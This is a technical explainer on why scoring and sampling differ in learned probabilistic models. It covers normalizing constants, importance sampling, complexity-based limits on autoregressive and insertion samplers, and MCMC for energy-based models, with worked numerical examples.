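# The gap between scoring and sampling in learned probabilistic models

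## Scoring, sampling and expected values

A probabilistic model describes mathematically how likely different outcomes are. In machine learning the outcomes are often sentences, images, molecules or sequences of moves in a game, and training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit a large set of examples. Scoring means computing the probability the model gives to a particular outcome. Sampling means producing outcomes at random, each with the frequency given by the model's distribution. Image generators rely on sampling, while file compressors rely on scoring because the ideal code for an outcome has a length, in bits, of minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. Many learned models do one well and the other badly, and sometimes a model's samples do not occur at the frequencies its scores imply.

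The distinction between scoring and sampling hardly matters when a distribution is small enough to list. For example, a weather model might assign probability 0.6 to sun, 0.3 to cloud and 0.1 to rain. Scoring cloud means looking up 0.3. Sampling means drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, then going down the list and adding up probabilities until the total passes u. A u below 0.6 gives sun, one between 0.6 and 0.9 gives cloud, and anything higher gives rain.

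Here a scoring program can be converted into a sampling program, and vice versa. Someone who has only the sampling program can run it on every possible string of random bits and count the strings that lead to rain. If the program uses r random bits, the probability of rain is that count divided by 2^r. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) gives this conversion and its reverse, using the learning-theory terms "evaluator" for a program that scores and "generator" for one that samples. However, the work grows exponentially with the number of bits.

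### Distributions too large to list

The table soon becomes too large to store or sum over, even for short strings and small images. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10^94 possible strings of twenty tokens. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images 28 pixels on a side.

Counting samples does not get around the problem either. Papamakarios (2019), in *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference*, works out a case with data spread evenly over an eight-dimensional cube of side 1. Put a ball of radius 0.01 around some point and wait for a sample to land in it: the expected wait is more than a thousand trillion samples. (For continuous data like these, any exact point has probability zero, so scoring means computing a density, the probability per unit of volume near the point.)

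A learned model therefore replaces the table with a program, whose design determines which operation is easy. Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Generative Modeling*, base their review on a theorem by Olav Kallenberg. It guarantees that, for most spaces statisticians work with, some function turns uniform random noise into correct samples, even if the distribution has no density. But the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding that function or show how well a network of a given size could approximate it.

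### Probabilities with and without the constant

Scoring also has a weaker form, which gives only relative probabilities. If the weather model stored the numbers 6, 3 and 1, we could tell that sun is twice as probable as cloud. To get the actual probability of sun, we would also need to divide 6 by the total of all the numbers, 10. This total is called the normalizing constant, usually written Z, or the partition function in physics.

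The same step causes trouble for neural networks. A network's raw output f(x) can be any real number. Taking exp(f(x)) makes it positive, and dividing by the sum or integral of exp(f) over all possible objects makes the results add up to one:

p(x) = exp(f(x)) / Z

In high dimensions, that sum can be computed exactly only for specially built models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats this as the central problem behind the variety of generative models, and describes each family as a different way to avoid Z or make it easier to compute.

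Z cancels in the ratio of two objects' probabilities under the same model, so unnormalized scores are enough to rank them. It does not cancel when the probabilities come from different models. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) illustrates this with two one-dimensional distributions that are meant to be mixed half and half. Adding their unnormalized densities gives the broader one a weight of about 0.72 instead of 0.5, because its Z is larger. A conditional model has a different Z for each input, so its unnormalized scores for answers to different questions are not comparable.

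Scoring an object, as the term is used here, produces a single number. In the literature on diffusion models, however, the "score function" is the gradient of the log density, ∇ log p(x), which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. Z does not vary with x, so it drops out of the gradient.

### The main families of models

An energy-based model gives each object an energy E(x) and makes its probability proportional to exp(−E(x)), so low energy means high probability. The network that computes E can have almost any form, provided the normalizing constant Z is finite. The model doesn't supply the value of Z or a built-in way to generate objects. The usual sampling method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes many small random moves between objects and, in the long run, visits them in proportion to their probability.

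An autoregressive model multiplies the probabilities of successive pieces, each given the pieces before it. Almost all large language models work this way. Each factor is a distribution over a single vocabulary, which is small enough to normalize by addition, so the product needs no further constant. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) explains that a transformer, the usual network for text, can process all positions of an existing text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones already drawn.

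A normalizing flow is an invertible map from simple noise to data. The model samples by drawing noise and applying the map. It scores a data point by applying the inverse map, computing the density of the resulting noise, and correcting for how much the map stretches space, using the change-of-variables formula. Both results are exact, but they require a restricted architecture. Noise and data must have the same dimension, every layer must be invertible, and the stretching factor must be efficient to compute. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) discusses flows alongside autoregressive models because both owe their exact likelihoods to restrictions on structure.

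A latent-variable model first draws a hidden variable z from a simple distribution and then draws the object from a distribution that depends on z. The best-known neural version is the variational autoencoder (VAE). Sampling takes two quick draws, but scoring requires an integral over every z that could have led to the object, so the VAE computes a lower bound on the log probability instead. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) also turn noise into objects but have no usable density. Papamakarios points out that if the noise has fewer dimensions than the data, the outputs lie on a thin surface, and the density is infinite there and zero everywhere else. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), most scientific simulators also produce outcomes readily, but the likelihood of any given outcome is intractable.

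Training a diffusion model means adding noise to data and fitting a network to remove it. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, traditionally over hundreds of steps, although Chen describes newer variants that need only one or a few. At each noise level, the network estimates the score function, which is the gradient of the log density and does not directly give a probability. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025), a review of molecular simulation methods, lists the lack of a closed-form likelihood among the drawbacks. *Generative Models*, a set of University of Washington course slides, describes a slow way to compute the likelihood by replacing the random denoising process with an ordinary differential equation and adding up the change in log density along its path. With an imperfect network, though, the equation and the random process produce somewhat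 different distributions, and the computed likelihood is the one under the equation's distribution.

| Family | Scoring a given object | Producing a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | Cheap up to the unknown Z; the full probability only by estimation | Slow and usually approximate (MCMC) |
| Autoregressive | Exact and cheap, with all positions in parallel | Exact but sequential, one piece at a time |
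| Normalizing flow | Exact; speed depends on the design | Exact; often one pass, slow in some designs |
| Latent-variable (VAE) | Only a lower bound or an estimate | Cheap: draw z, then decode |
| GAN | No usable density | Cheap: one pass |
| Diffusion | A bound, or a slow numerical integration | Approximate, usually over many steps |

### Cost, hardness and fidelity

The table includes different kinds of gaps, which need different remedies. In one kind, both operations are possible, but one takes far more time or far more sequential steps. Autoregressive text models are a common example. Engineering can narrow such a gap, and more hardware may make it tolerable.

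In a gap of hardness, one operation is easy and no efficient algorithm exists for the other, so faster chips do not help. Proofs of such gaps nearly always rely on an unproven assumption from complexity theory or cryptography. The two kinds of gap are easy to confuse, because a fast method for computing some Z may exist even if every known method is slow.

With a gap of fidelity, a model can both score and sample, perhaps quickly, but the samples do not follow the distribution that the scores describe. Numerical shortcuts are a common cause. Langevin dynamics, a popular MCMC method, follows the gradient of the energy with some added noise, and Dai and Du note that it is biased at any finite step size unless an extra accept-or-reject step corrects it. A chain that has not run long enough also produces biased samples. Sometimes the gap is deliberate. Tewari lists "top-k" sampling, which discards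 all but the k most probable tokens at each step, among the standard ways of generating text. This method never generates a sentence that needs one of the discarded tokens, even though the sentence has a positive probability under the model.

"Energy-Inspired Models: Learning with Sampler-Induced Distributions" removes the mismatch between sampler and model by defining the model as the distribution the sampler produces. In the simplest version, the program draws K candidates from an easy distribution and keeps one, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(−E), where E is the candidate's energy. Sampling is then exact by definition. But the probability of a given output depends on all the other candidates that could have been drawn with it, and the sum over them is intractable, so scoring has to use a lower bound.

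The gap between scoring and sampling concerns how a model's scores relate to its own samples, which is separate from whether the model fits the world. Papamakarios cites experiments in which researchers trained a flow like a GAN and got realistic images from a model with poor average log likelihood. A flow's scores describe its own samples exactly, so the model had a poor fit to the data by that measure, not a mismatch between its scores and samples.

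### Why averages need samples

Much of the practical interest in a model lies in averages: how often a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the mean energy of a molecule, the expected payoff of a plan. The expected value of a quantity f under a distribution p is

E[f] = Σ p(x) f(x)

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous objects. Perfect scoring does not deliver this number, because the sum runs over every object, and for twenty tokens of text that means 10^94 terms. Scoring a million hand-picked sentences would show how much probability those sentences hold between them, and would leave f unknown on all the rest.

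Sampling avoids the sum by drawing N objects from p and averaging f over them. This average, called the Monte Carlo estimate, can be computed without knowing any probabilities, because more probable objects tend to be drawn more often. Doucet, in *Statistical Computing & Monte Carlo Methods*, states that the estimate equals the true expected value on average and that its variance is the variance of f divided by N. The typical error is therefore the standard deviation of f divided by the square root of N. If the true frequency of some event is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.3, so 100 samples give an error of about 0.03. Each tenfold reduction in error takes a hundred times as many samples, so an error of about 0.003 takes 10,000.

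The error of a sampling estimate shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. UBC's lecture slides *Monte Carlo methods* compare this with rules that evaluate a function on a regular grid, whose error shrinks only like n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. Smoother functions do better, but d stays in the exponent, so grid rules are worse than sampling when d is large. Sampling does poorly with rare events, however. The University of Arizona's *Importance sampling* explains that if f is large only on some improbable set of objects, nearly all the samples miss that set.

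### Correcting samples with weights

Often the available samples come from the wrong distribution. The target p may have no practical sampler, or the model q that produces the samples may be slightly off. Importance sampling repairs the average by weighting each sample with the ratio of the two probabilities, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The justification is a single line of algebra:

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

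The right-hand side is an expected value under q, so we can estimate it with samples from q if two conditions hold. First, q must give some probability to every object that matters under p, because weighting the samples can't correct for objects that never appear among them. Second, we must be able to score each sample under both p and q. Flows and autoregressive models can score their own samples, but a GAN can't, however good its samples are.

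Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two states, A and B, whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Each sample's weight is its true probability divided by its model probability, so A has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and B has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If 1,000 samples from the model split evenly, the unweighted estimate of A's probability is 0.5. The weighted estimate is (500 × 1.8)/1,000 = 0.9, which is the true value.

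If p is known only up to its normalizing constant, the self-normalized form still works. It divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Suppose we know only that A is nine times as probable as B. The unnormalized weights could then be 9 and 1, and the estimate is (500 × 9)/(500 × 9 + 500 × 1), again 0.9. Dividing by a random quantity introduces a small bias, which vanishes quickly as the number of samples grows (Elvira, 2018).

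The correction uses up information. Half of the 1,000 samples were Bs, which now count for little. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that the weighted set is worth:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 500 × 3.24 + 500 × 0.04 = 1,640. The effective sample size is 1,000,000/1,640, or about 610, which is 61 percent of the original sample size. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the effective sample size, so it can also be computed without Z.

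The figure is a rule of thumb. Elvira traces the idea to the ratio of the plain Monte Carlo estimator's variance to the weighted estimator's. The true ratio depends on f, which the formula above omits. In the two-state example, estimating the frequency of A from 1,000 direct samples from the truth gives a standard error of 0.0095. The ordinary weighted estimate from the model's samples has a standard error of 0.028, much larger than 61 percent would suggest. The self-normalized estimate's standard error is 0.0057, better than direct sampling, because chance errors in its numerator and denominator largely cancel.

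The usual reason importance sampling fails is that the object is large. Suppose an object consists of ten independent parts, each with the mild mismatch of states A and B. The weights multiply, so the effective fraction of the samples is 0.61 to the tenth power, or about 0.007, and 10,000 samples are worth roughly 70. The loss grows exponentially with the number of parts, and the UBC slides show the same growth for Gaussian distributions. The error still shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but the constant in front becomes very large. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, says that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also produce infinite variance.

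A high effective sample size does not guarantee an accurate estimate. If the model in the example instead gave B a probability of only 0.001 when the true probability is 0.5, a run of 100 samples would contain no B about nine times in ten. In those runs all the weights are equal, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 100, yet the self-normalized estimate of B's frequency is zero. If both distributions are normalized, the error can be detected because the weights average about 0.5 when they should average 1. If Z is unknown, that check is unavailable and nothing in the sample reveals the error.

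## Products and prime factors: proofs that neither ability gives the other

Suppose a program has to output a random triple [pq, p, q], where p and q are primes with a given number of digits and pq is their product. The program can pick two primes, say 3 and 5, multiply them and print [15, 3, 5]. Scoring a triple is also easy, at least up to a constant. A scorer only has to check that the last two numbers are primes of the right length and that their product is the first number, because all triples that pass are equally probable.

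An autoregressive model writes from left to right, so it has to produce the 15 first. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, credit Gabriel Wu with observing in 2023 that a model that keeps no hidden memory between tokens cannot do this task efficiently unless factoring is easy. Suppose a model did produce the triples with the right frequencies. Anyone could then find the factors of 15 by typing "[15," and letting the model continue. The model works from the visible text alone, so it makes no difference who wrote the 15. Only two triples start with 15, [15, 3, 5] and [15, 5, 3], so the continuation has to contain the factors. The same procedure would factor the product of two 300-digit primes, a problem for which nobody has published an efficient method.

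The conditional probabilities that an autoregressive model multiplies exist for every distribution, but they may take far too long to compute or sample from. The difficulty would disappear if the model could write the primes before their product, as [p, q, pq].

Settling for approximately correct frequencies doesn't help. Let u(s) be the correct probability that a triple starts with the product s. Say the model starts with s with probability a(s), and then factors it correctly with probability c(s). The overlap between the two distributions (the probability they have in common) is at most

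Σ min(u(s), a(s)c(s)) ≤ Σ √(u(s)a(s)c(s)) ≤ √(Σ u(s)c(s))

where the last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the a(s) add up to 1. The sum under the final root is the model's success rate at factoring random products. If no efficient program factors more than one random product in a million, then no efficient left-to-right model overlaps with the correct distribution by more than one part in a thousand.

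### Evaluators and generators

In Wu's example, whole triples are easy to score and to sample, and only the left-to-right steps are hard. Older results separate scoring from sampling for the whole object. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) introduced the terms "evaluator" and "generator" and gave a class of distributions with small generators but, very probably, no small evaluators.

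Each distribution in the class comes from a circuit of OR gates. An output bit is 1 if any of the random input bits connected to it is 1. Outputs can share inputs, which makes them correlated. Sampling only requires drawing the input bits and computing the ORs. Three inputs per output are enough for the hardness result.

The proof that scoring is hard turns the probability of one output into a count of solutions. For example, three variables x1, x2 and x3, each 0 or 1, might have to meet two requirements, "x1 or x2" and "x2 or x3". Five of the eight assignments meet both. The circuit's random inputs are the three variables and one switch for each of the three pairs of variables. For each pair, the circuit outputs the switch and the OR of the switch and the two variables.

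One possible output has switches of 0 for the two required pairs, a switch of 1 for the third pair, and an OR of 1 for every pair. The switches take these values with probability 1/8. The third pair's OR is then 1 whatever its variables are, but the OR of each required pair is 1 only if at least one of its variables is 1. Five of the eight assignments meet this condition for both required pairs. The output therefore has probability 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64, and multiplying by 64 gives the number of solutions, 5.

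Finding one solution of such a formula is trivial, because setting every variable to 1 works, but counting the solutions is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting any kind of object that a program can check quickly. Kearns and colleagues conclude that the class has no polynomial-size evaluators unless #P is contained in P/poly. P/poly contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input length) with a polynomial amount of stored advice for each input length.

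Even so, a learner can recover the whole circuit from samples. A gate with three inputs outputs 0 one time in eight, so the learner can work out how many inputs a gate has from how often it outputs 0. If two such gates are both 0 one time in 32, they have five distinct inputs between them, so they share one. Kearns and colleagues extend this reasoning to small groups of gates and get an efficient algorithm when each gate has few inputs. The recovered circuit is a perfect sampler, but the learner still has no practical way to score its samples.

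The opposite can happen too. Naor's 1996 paper *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* presents a class of distributions for which a learner can efficiently find an evaluator, but finding a generator that even approximates the distribution is infeasible.

### When counting and sampling go together

For many combinatorial problems, though, each ability does give the other. If a distribution is uniform over N solutions, each has probability 1/N, so scoring an object requires checking that it is a solution and knowing N, the normalizing constant. In 1986 Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that, under a condition called self-reducibility, there is an efficient method for estimating N if and only if there is an efficient method for sampling solutions almost uniformly.

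*Relationship between Counting and Sampling* (Vigoda, 2006) demonstrates both directions with matchings. A matching is a set of edges in a graph, no two of which touch. A path of four points A, B, C and D has five matchings: the empty set, AB, BC, CD, and AB together with CD.

We can count the matchings of the path ABCD by sampling them at random. About 3/5 of the samples should not contain the edge CD. We then delete CD and sample from the smaller graph, where about 2/3 of the matchings don't contain BC. After we delete BC too, about half don't contain AB. The product 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5 is the fraction of the path's matchings that have no edges. Only one matching has no edges, so there are five matchings in total.

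This works because it breaks a tiny probability into a product of fractions that are each at least one half. The textbook chapter *Sampling and counting* bounds the total number of samples by about 75m²/ε² for m edges and a relative error of ε, with a success probability of at least 3/4. With 100 edges and a 10 percent error, the bound is about 75 million samples. Waiting for one particular matching to turn up would fail on a graph of 100 separate edges, which has 2^100 matchings, or about 10^30.

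We can use a counter to sample a matching by deciding on one edge at a time. Two of the five matchings contain CD, so we include it with probability 2/5, then continue with the part of the graph that is still free. If the counts are only approximate, small errors build up over the steps. Vigoda corrects them by computing how likely the procedure was to produce its final matching and discarding over-represented matchings more often.

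Self-reducibility means that fixing one part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. For example, deciding the first edge of a matching leaves a matching problem on a smaller graph, and the theorem assumes a sampler or counter that works on all these graphs. Wu's triples lack this property. Once the first number is 15, the remaining task is to factor 15, and the program that picks two primes and multiplies them does not help with that. Flipping the input coins of the OR-gate circuits likewise gives no efficient way to force particular outputs. Kearns and colleagues also ask for exact probabilities, whereas the theorem provides only estimates.

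### Satisfiable formulas

In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021), Lin, Jaech and colleagues applied this kind of argument to the main families of sequence models. They used strings that consist of a logical formula followed by an assignment of 0s and 1s that makes it true. One such string is "(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)" followed by 1101. Scoring a string is easy because the program only has to check the assignment against the formula. It gives the string weight (1/3)^(length + 1) if the assignment makes the formula true, and zero otherwise. The sum of all the weights is finite, so they define a probability distribution.

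An autoregressive model would have to read the formula and then give a probability for the first bit of the assignment. We could use that probability to tell whether a formula has a solution. Given any formula, we can add a new first variable and make the new formula true whenever that variable is 0 or the original formula is true. The new formula always has a solution that starts with 0, and it has one that starts with 1 only if the original has a solution. So the model gives 1 a positive probability exactly when the original formula is satisfiable.

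Satisfiability is NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. A standard autoregressive model does a polynomial amount of computation per token, and its parameters correspond to the stored advice in P/poly. Lin and colleagues conclude that if NP is not contained in P/poly, no such model can represent this distribution, regardless of training time or data.

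The result still holds when less is required of the model. No such model even has the right support, the set of strings with positive probability. Real language models usually give every string positive probability, and for these the theorem is that the model must rank some impossible string at least as high as a possible one of similar length. For some distributions, approximating the nonzero conditional probabilities to within any constant factor is also hard, even with a randomized algorithm.

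Each alternative gives up something else, as their comparison of four families shows:

| Family | Parameters stay compact | Scoring a string | Sampling and normalizing | Possible supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | Efficient | Efficient | Some sets that a program can check in polynomial time, but not all |
| Energy-based | Yes | Efficient, up to the constant | Not efficient in general | All such sets, but no NP-complete ones |
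| Autoregressive with latent variables | Yes | Not efficient in general | Efficient | Every set in NP |
| Lookup table | No | Efficient | Efficient | Any set |

Energy-based models get their extra power by skipping the sum over all possible continuations. Reweighting a language model's text by a reward can make sampling hard for the same reason. In latent-variable models, the difficult sum is instead over the hidden strings that could have produced the visible one. Lookup tables avoid both problems, but the number of entries they need grows exponentially with the length of the string.

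### Memory and the order of writing

The theorems of Lin and colleagues cover models that compute the probability of each next token. A model could conceivably draw the next token from the correct distribution without being able to compute its probability. Arnon and colleagues allow for this by letting each step run any efficient randomized program on the text so far. A transformer fits their definition even though it stores intermediate results between tokens, because it could recompute them from the visible text.

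Building on work by Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng, they give an exact criterion for which distributions such a sampler can produce. The criterion uses the difference between entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is to an observer with unlimited computing power, and pseudoentropy, which measures how unpredictable it looks to an observer with limited time. Given a long product pq, the rest of the triple has at most one bit of entropy, since only the order of the two primes is unknown, but it looks less predictable to someone who cannot factor the product.

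Next-block pseudoentropy is the sum of this apparent unpredictability over all the tokens, each given the correct text before it. An efficient left-to-right sampler without memory exists if this sum is close to the true entropy of the whole string, but not if the sum is well above it.

The obstacle in Wu's example also appears with any one-way function, a function f that is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. The string to produce is f(x) followed by x. Arnon and colleagues measure a sampler's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log2(correct probability / sampler's probability) over strings from the correct distribution. If a sampler's divergence is D bits, anyone could give it f(x), let it continue, and get a valid input with probability at least 2^(−D). With a divergence of 10 bits, this would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts on average, far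 too often for a one-way function with long inputs.

A sampler with hidden memory can avoid this problem by storing x and writing f(x) first. But Arnon and colleagues show that a sampler with k bits of memory can be replaced by one with none, using roughly 2^k times as much computation, up to polynomial factors. At each step, the replacement simulates many runs of the original from the beginning, keeps those that agree with the visible text, and uses their memory contents to estimate what the original's memory would contain. Twenty bits of memory have about a million possible contents, which a computer can handle, but 256 bits have about 10^77. If k grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, the replacement stays efficient, so a memory that small doesn't remove the limits on samplers without memory.

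The factor 2^k may not be necessary. Arnon and colleagues prove that estimating the memory's distribution only from independent samples takes at least 3 × 2^(k−3) samples in the worst case to reach a modest accuracy, or about 390,000 for 20 bits. Their proof leaves open whether some other method would be more efficient, but they offer an intuition for why it might not be. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from random bits. A sampler with memory can store the seed and write out the string, while one without memory seems to need to search through all possible seeds.

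Changing the order of writing also avoids the problem. An insertion model can put its next token anywhere in the text, so it can write 3 and 5 and then insert 15 in front of them. A model that always wrote from right to left could do the same, so this example shows only that left-to-right is the wrong order for the task. The output of a pseudorandom generator is a better test, because an efficient, memoryless model cannot sample it in any order chosen in advance. Yet Arnon and colleagues construct a generator whose output an insertion model can sample exactly.

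The method hides the seed in the text. The model first writes t groups of t random bits. Each group gives one bit of the seed, according to whether its number of 1s is odd or even. The model can recompute the seed from the visible text, and uses it to append the pseudorandom string. Finally, it goes back to the groups and inserts a random bit before or after each original bit, choosing the side at random. If the two bits in a pair are equal, the original is still known, but if they differ, nobody can tell which one is the original, and one such pair is enough to hide whether its group had an odd or even number of 1s. A group's seed bit is therefore exposed only if all t of its pairs are equal, which happens with probability 2^(−t). For t = 30, the chance that any part of the seed is exposed is below one in 30 million.

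Insertion also has limits, because under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, Arnon and colleagues construct a distribution that an ordinary program can sample efficiently but a memoryless insertion model cannot. Their construction uses a very large alphabet, in which the number of bits per token grows in proportion to the length of the text. It is unclear whether such a large alphabet is necessary.

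### The assumptions behind the proofs

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| No efficient left-to-right model for [pq, p, q] | Factoring random products is hard |
| The same for f(x) followed by x; insertion beats every fixed order | One-way functions exist |
| Some distributions are out of reach for insertion models | One-way functions exist that resist even some attacks of nearly exponential size |
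| Autoregressive models cannot represent the satisfiability distribution | NP is not contained in P/poly |
| OR-gate circuits have no small evaluators | #P is not contained in P/poly |
| Approximate counting matches near-uniform sampling; k bits of memory cost at most about 2^k | Nothing unproven |

Apart from the extra-strong one-way functions, the assumptions get weaker going down the table. If factoring random products is hard, then multiplying primes is a one-way function. If one-way functions exist that small circuits cannot invert, then neither NP nor #P is contained in P/poly. A fast factoring algorithm would therefore remove only the first row, and any other one-way function could replace multiplication. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would remove the second, third and fourth rows. Arnon and colleagues also cite a result in the other direction, by Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid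 Levin. If every efficient function were easy to invert on average, efficient left-to-right sampling would always be possible. There would also be no cryptography in that case. But a complete break of today's public-key systems would not show that NP is contained in P/poly, because nobody has shown that breaking them is NP-complete.

### What the proofs imply for trained models

These limits apply to every training method because they concern whether suitable parameters exist. Even when they exist, finding them can be hard. Kearns and colleagues consider probabilistic finite automata, which move at random between a finite number of states and emit a symbol at each move. Under an assumption about learning from noisy data, no efficient algorithm can learn to score an automaton's outputs from samples alone, although scoring them is easy given the automaton's description.

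The proofs concern how the required work or number of parameters grows as strings get longer, so they are less informative about how a particular model performs at a particular length. A large model can memorize many short cases. For example, there are only 21 two-digit primes, so a table of 441 pairs is enough to produce Wu's triples at that size.

The satisfiability result is also a worst-case result. It guarantees that any given model fails on some sufficiently long formulas, but those formulas may be rare. In Lin and colleagues' construction, each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings but divides the weight of each by three. All the strings longer than 1,000 bits together have a weight below 10^(−176) before normalization. A model could be wrong about all of them and its samples would look the same. The results based on factoring and one-way functions are more worrying, because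 in those the model fails on typical cases.

Greater expressive power in theory also doesn't guarantee a better model. In pilot experiments, Lin and colleagues trained energy-based models of text and found that they predicted held-out text worse than comparable autoregressive models. They got small but consistent improvements on three datasets by multiplying an autoregressive model's probabilities by a learned correction. They suggest several possible reasons why the pure energy-based models did poorly, including inefficient training. The limits on autoregressive models were evidently not the main constraint in these experiments.

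The usual reply to Wu's example is to let the model write p and q in a hidden scratchpad before printing [pq, p, q], which makes the task easy. The scratchpad is then a latent variable, as is the hidden reasoning of current language models. Lin and colleagues point out that it has to come before the answer, because hidden text added afterwards gives no extra power. The scratchpad can also be very large by the standards of Arnon and colleagues' theorem. A thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 hold more than 15,000 bits, and a simulation that takes 2^15,000 steps is no practical restriction. However, exact scoring may now require a sum over all the scratch texts that could have led to the answer.

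A scratchpad solves Wu's problem only when the model chooses the primes. If a user supplies a 600-digit product and asks for its factors, the scratchpad doesn't contain anything useful yet, so the model has to factor the number.

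## Energy-based models: relative scores without samples

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is an energy-based model with two layers of units, each either on (1) or off (0). The visible units hold the data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, and the hidden units represent patterns among them. Dai and Du write the energy as

E(x, y) = −Σ bᵢxᵢ − Σ aⱼyⱼ − Σ xᵢAᵢⱼyⱼ

where x is the visible layer, y is the hidden layer, and a, b and A are learned numbers. A positive weight Aᵢⱼ lowers the energy when xᵢ and yⱼ are both on, so that combination becomes more probable. "Restricted" means that units in the same layer have no weights between them.

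This restriction lets us sum over the hidden layer one unit at a time. The unnormalized probability of a visible pattern is then

exp(Σ bᵢxᵢ) × Πⱼ (1 + exp(aⱼ + Σ xᵢAᵢⱼ))

Suppose two visible units record whether a viewer liked each of two films, and there is one hidden unit. Let each b be −1, a be −2 and both weights be 2. The formula gives scores of 1.135 for liking neither film, 0.736 for only the first, 0.736 for only the second, and 1.135 for both. A viewer is therefore 1.54 times as likely to like both films as only the first. To get the probability of liking both, we also need to compute the total, Z = 3.742, and divide by it, which gives 0.303.

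With two films, Z has four terms. With a 28-by-28 image it has 2^784, but comparing two images still takes only two evaluations of the formula. Sampling is harder because we can't read the locations of the probable images off the formula. A sampler has to search for them among all possible images, nearly all of which look like static.

In deep energy models, a neural network computes the energy in place of the formula. If one image has an energy 2 units lower than another, it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Adding the energies of two models multiplies their distributions, so we can combine requirements without knowing either model's Z. The text models that Lin and colleagues trained have the same form, as do the physical energies of molecules. A reward for generated text can also serve as a negative energy.

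### Sampling by small moves

The Metropolis algorithm, a classic MCMC method, needs only energy differences. It repeats three steps:

1. Make a small random change to the current object x, such as flipping one pixel, to get a candidate x′.
2. Compute the difference E(x′) − E(x).
3. If the energy fell, move to x′. If it rose by d, move with probability exp(−d), and otherwise stay at x and count it again.

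Suppose object A is nine times as probable as object B, and a chain moves only between these two. From B it always moves to A, and from A it moves to B one time in nine. If the chain spends 90 percent of its time at A, it moves equally often in each direction, because 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 × 1. The rule assumes that proposing x′ from x is as likely as proposing x from x′. The more general Metropolis–Hastings algorithm corrects for asymmetric proposals.

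RBMs allow larger moves because the hidden units are independent given the visible layer. We can redraw all the hidden units at once, then do the same for the visible units, which is a form of Gibbs sampling. In the example, if the viewer likes both films, the hidden unit turns on with probability 0.88. The viewer then likes each film with probability 0.73 if the hidden unit is on and 0.27 if it is off.

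For continuous data, each step of Langevin dynamics is

x_new = x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) ξ

Here η is the step size and ξ is random Gaussian noise with variance 1. The gradient term moves the image toward lower energy, and the noise keeps it from settling at a minimum. If the noise is scaled by less than √(2η), the chain stays at lower energies than samples from the model's distribution would.

### Two wells and a barrier

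All these methods can get stuck. For example, an energy landscape might have two equally wide wells, one holding 0.9 of the probability and the other 0.1, separated by a barrier that rises 12 energy units above the bottom of the lighter well. A chain in the lighter well crosses the barrier with probability about e^(−12) per attempt, or about once in 160,000 attempts.

The heavier well holds 0.9 of the probability. We estimate this by running a chain and measuring the fraction of steps it spends in that well. If the chain starts in the lighter well and runs for 10,000 steps, it never leaves in about 94 percent of runs, even if every step is an attempt to cross. In those runs, the estimate is exactly 0.

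The samples don't reveal the error, because all 10,000 values are 0 and the estimated standard error is therefore 0 too. But anyone who knew where both wells were could calculate the 9-to-1 ratio from the model's energies at the two bottoms. The bottom of the heavier well is 2.2 energy units lower than the bottom of the lighter one, which makes it nine times as probable.

Running the chain for longer eventually gives an accurate estimate, but this requires many round trips between the wells. Leaving the heavier well takes nine times as many attempts as leaving the lighter one, so a round trip takes about 1.6 million steps. Each additional energy unit of barrier multiplies the wait by 2.7. Starting several chains in different places can reveal the problem but doesn't solve it. If half of them start in each well, their combined estimate is about 0.5.

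### Why training needs samples

Maximum likelihood training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make the training data as probable as possible. For one example x, it tries to reduce −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z. The constant Z also depends on θ, and its derivative is

∂ log Z / ∂θ = (1/Z) Σ exp(−E(x)) × (−∂E(x)/∂θ) = −Σ p(x) ∂E(x)/∂θ

The last sum is an average under the model's own distribution. The gradient of the training loss is therefore

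(average of ∂E/∂θ over the data) − (average of ∂E/∂θ over the model's samples)

Each training step lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the model's samples, until the two averages agree. For an RBM, a step increases the weight Aᵢⱼ if units i and j are on together more often with real data than in the model's samples.

A stuck chain can therefore spoil the training as well as the final estimate. Suppose a model already has the correct weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so training should not change it. If its chain is stuck in the lighter well, the model appears to have no probability in the heavier one. The next training step then lowers the energy of the heavier well and raises that of the lighter one, which makes a correct model worse.

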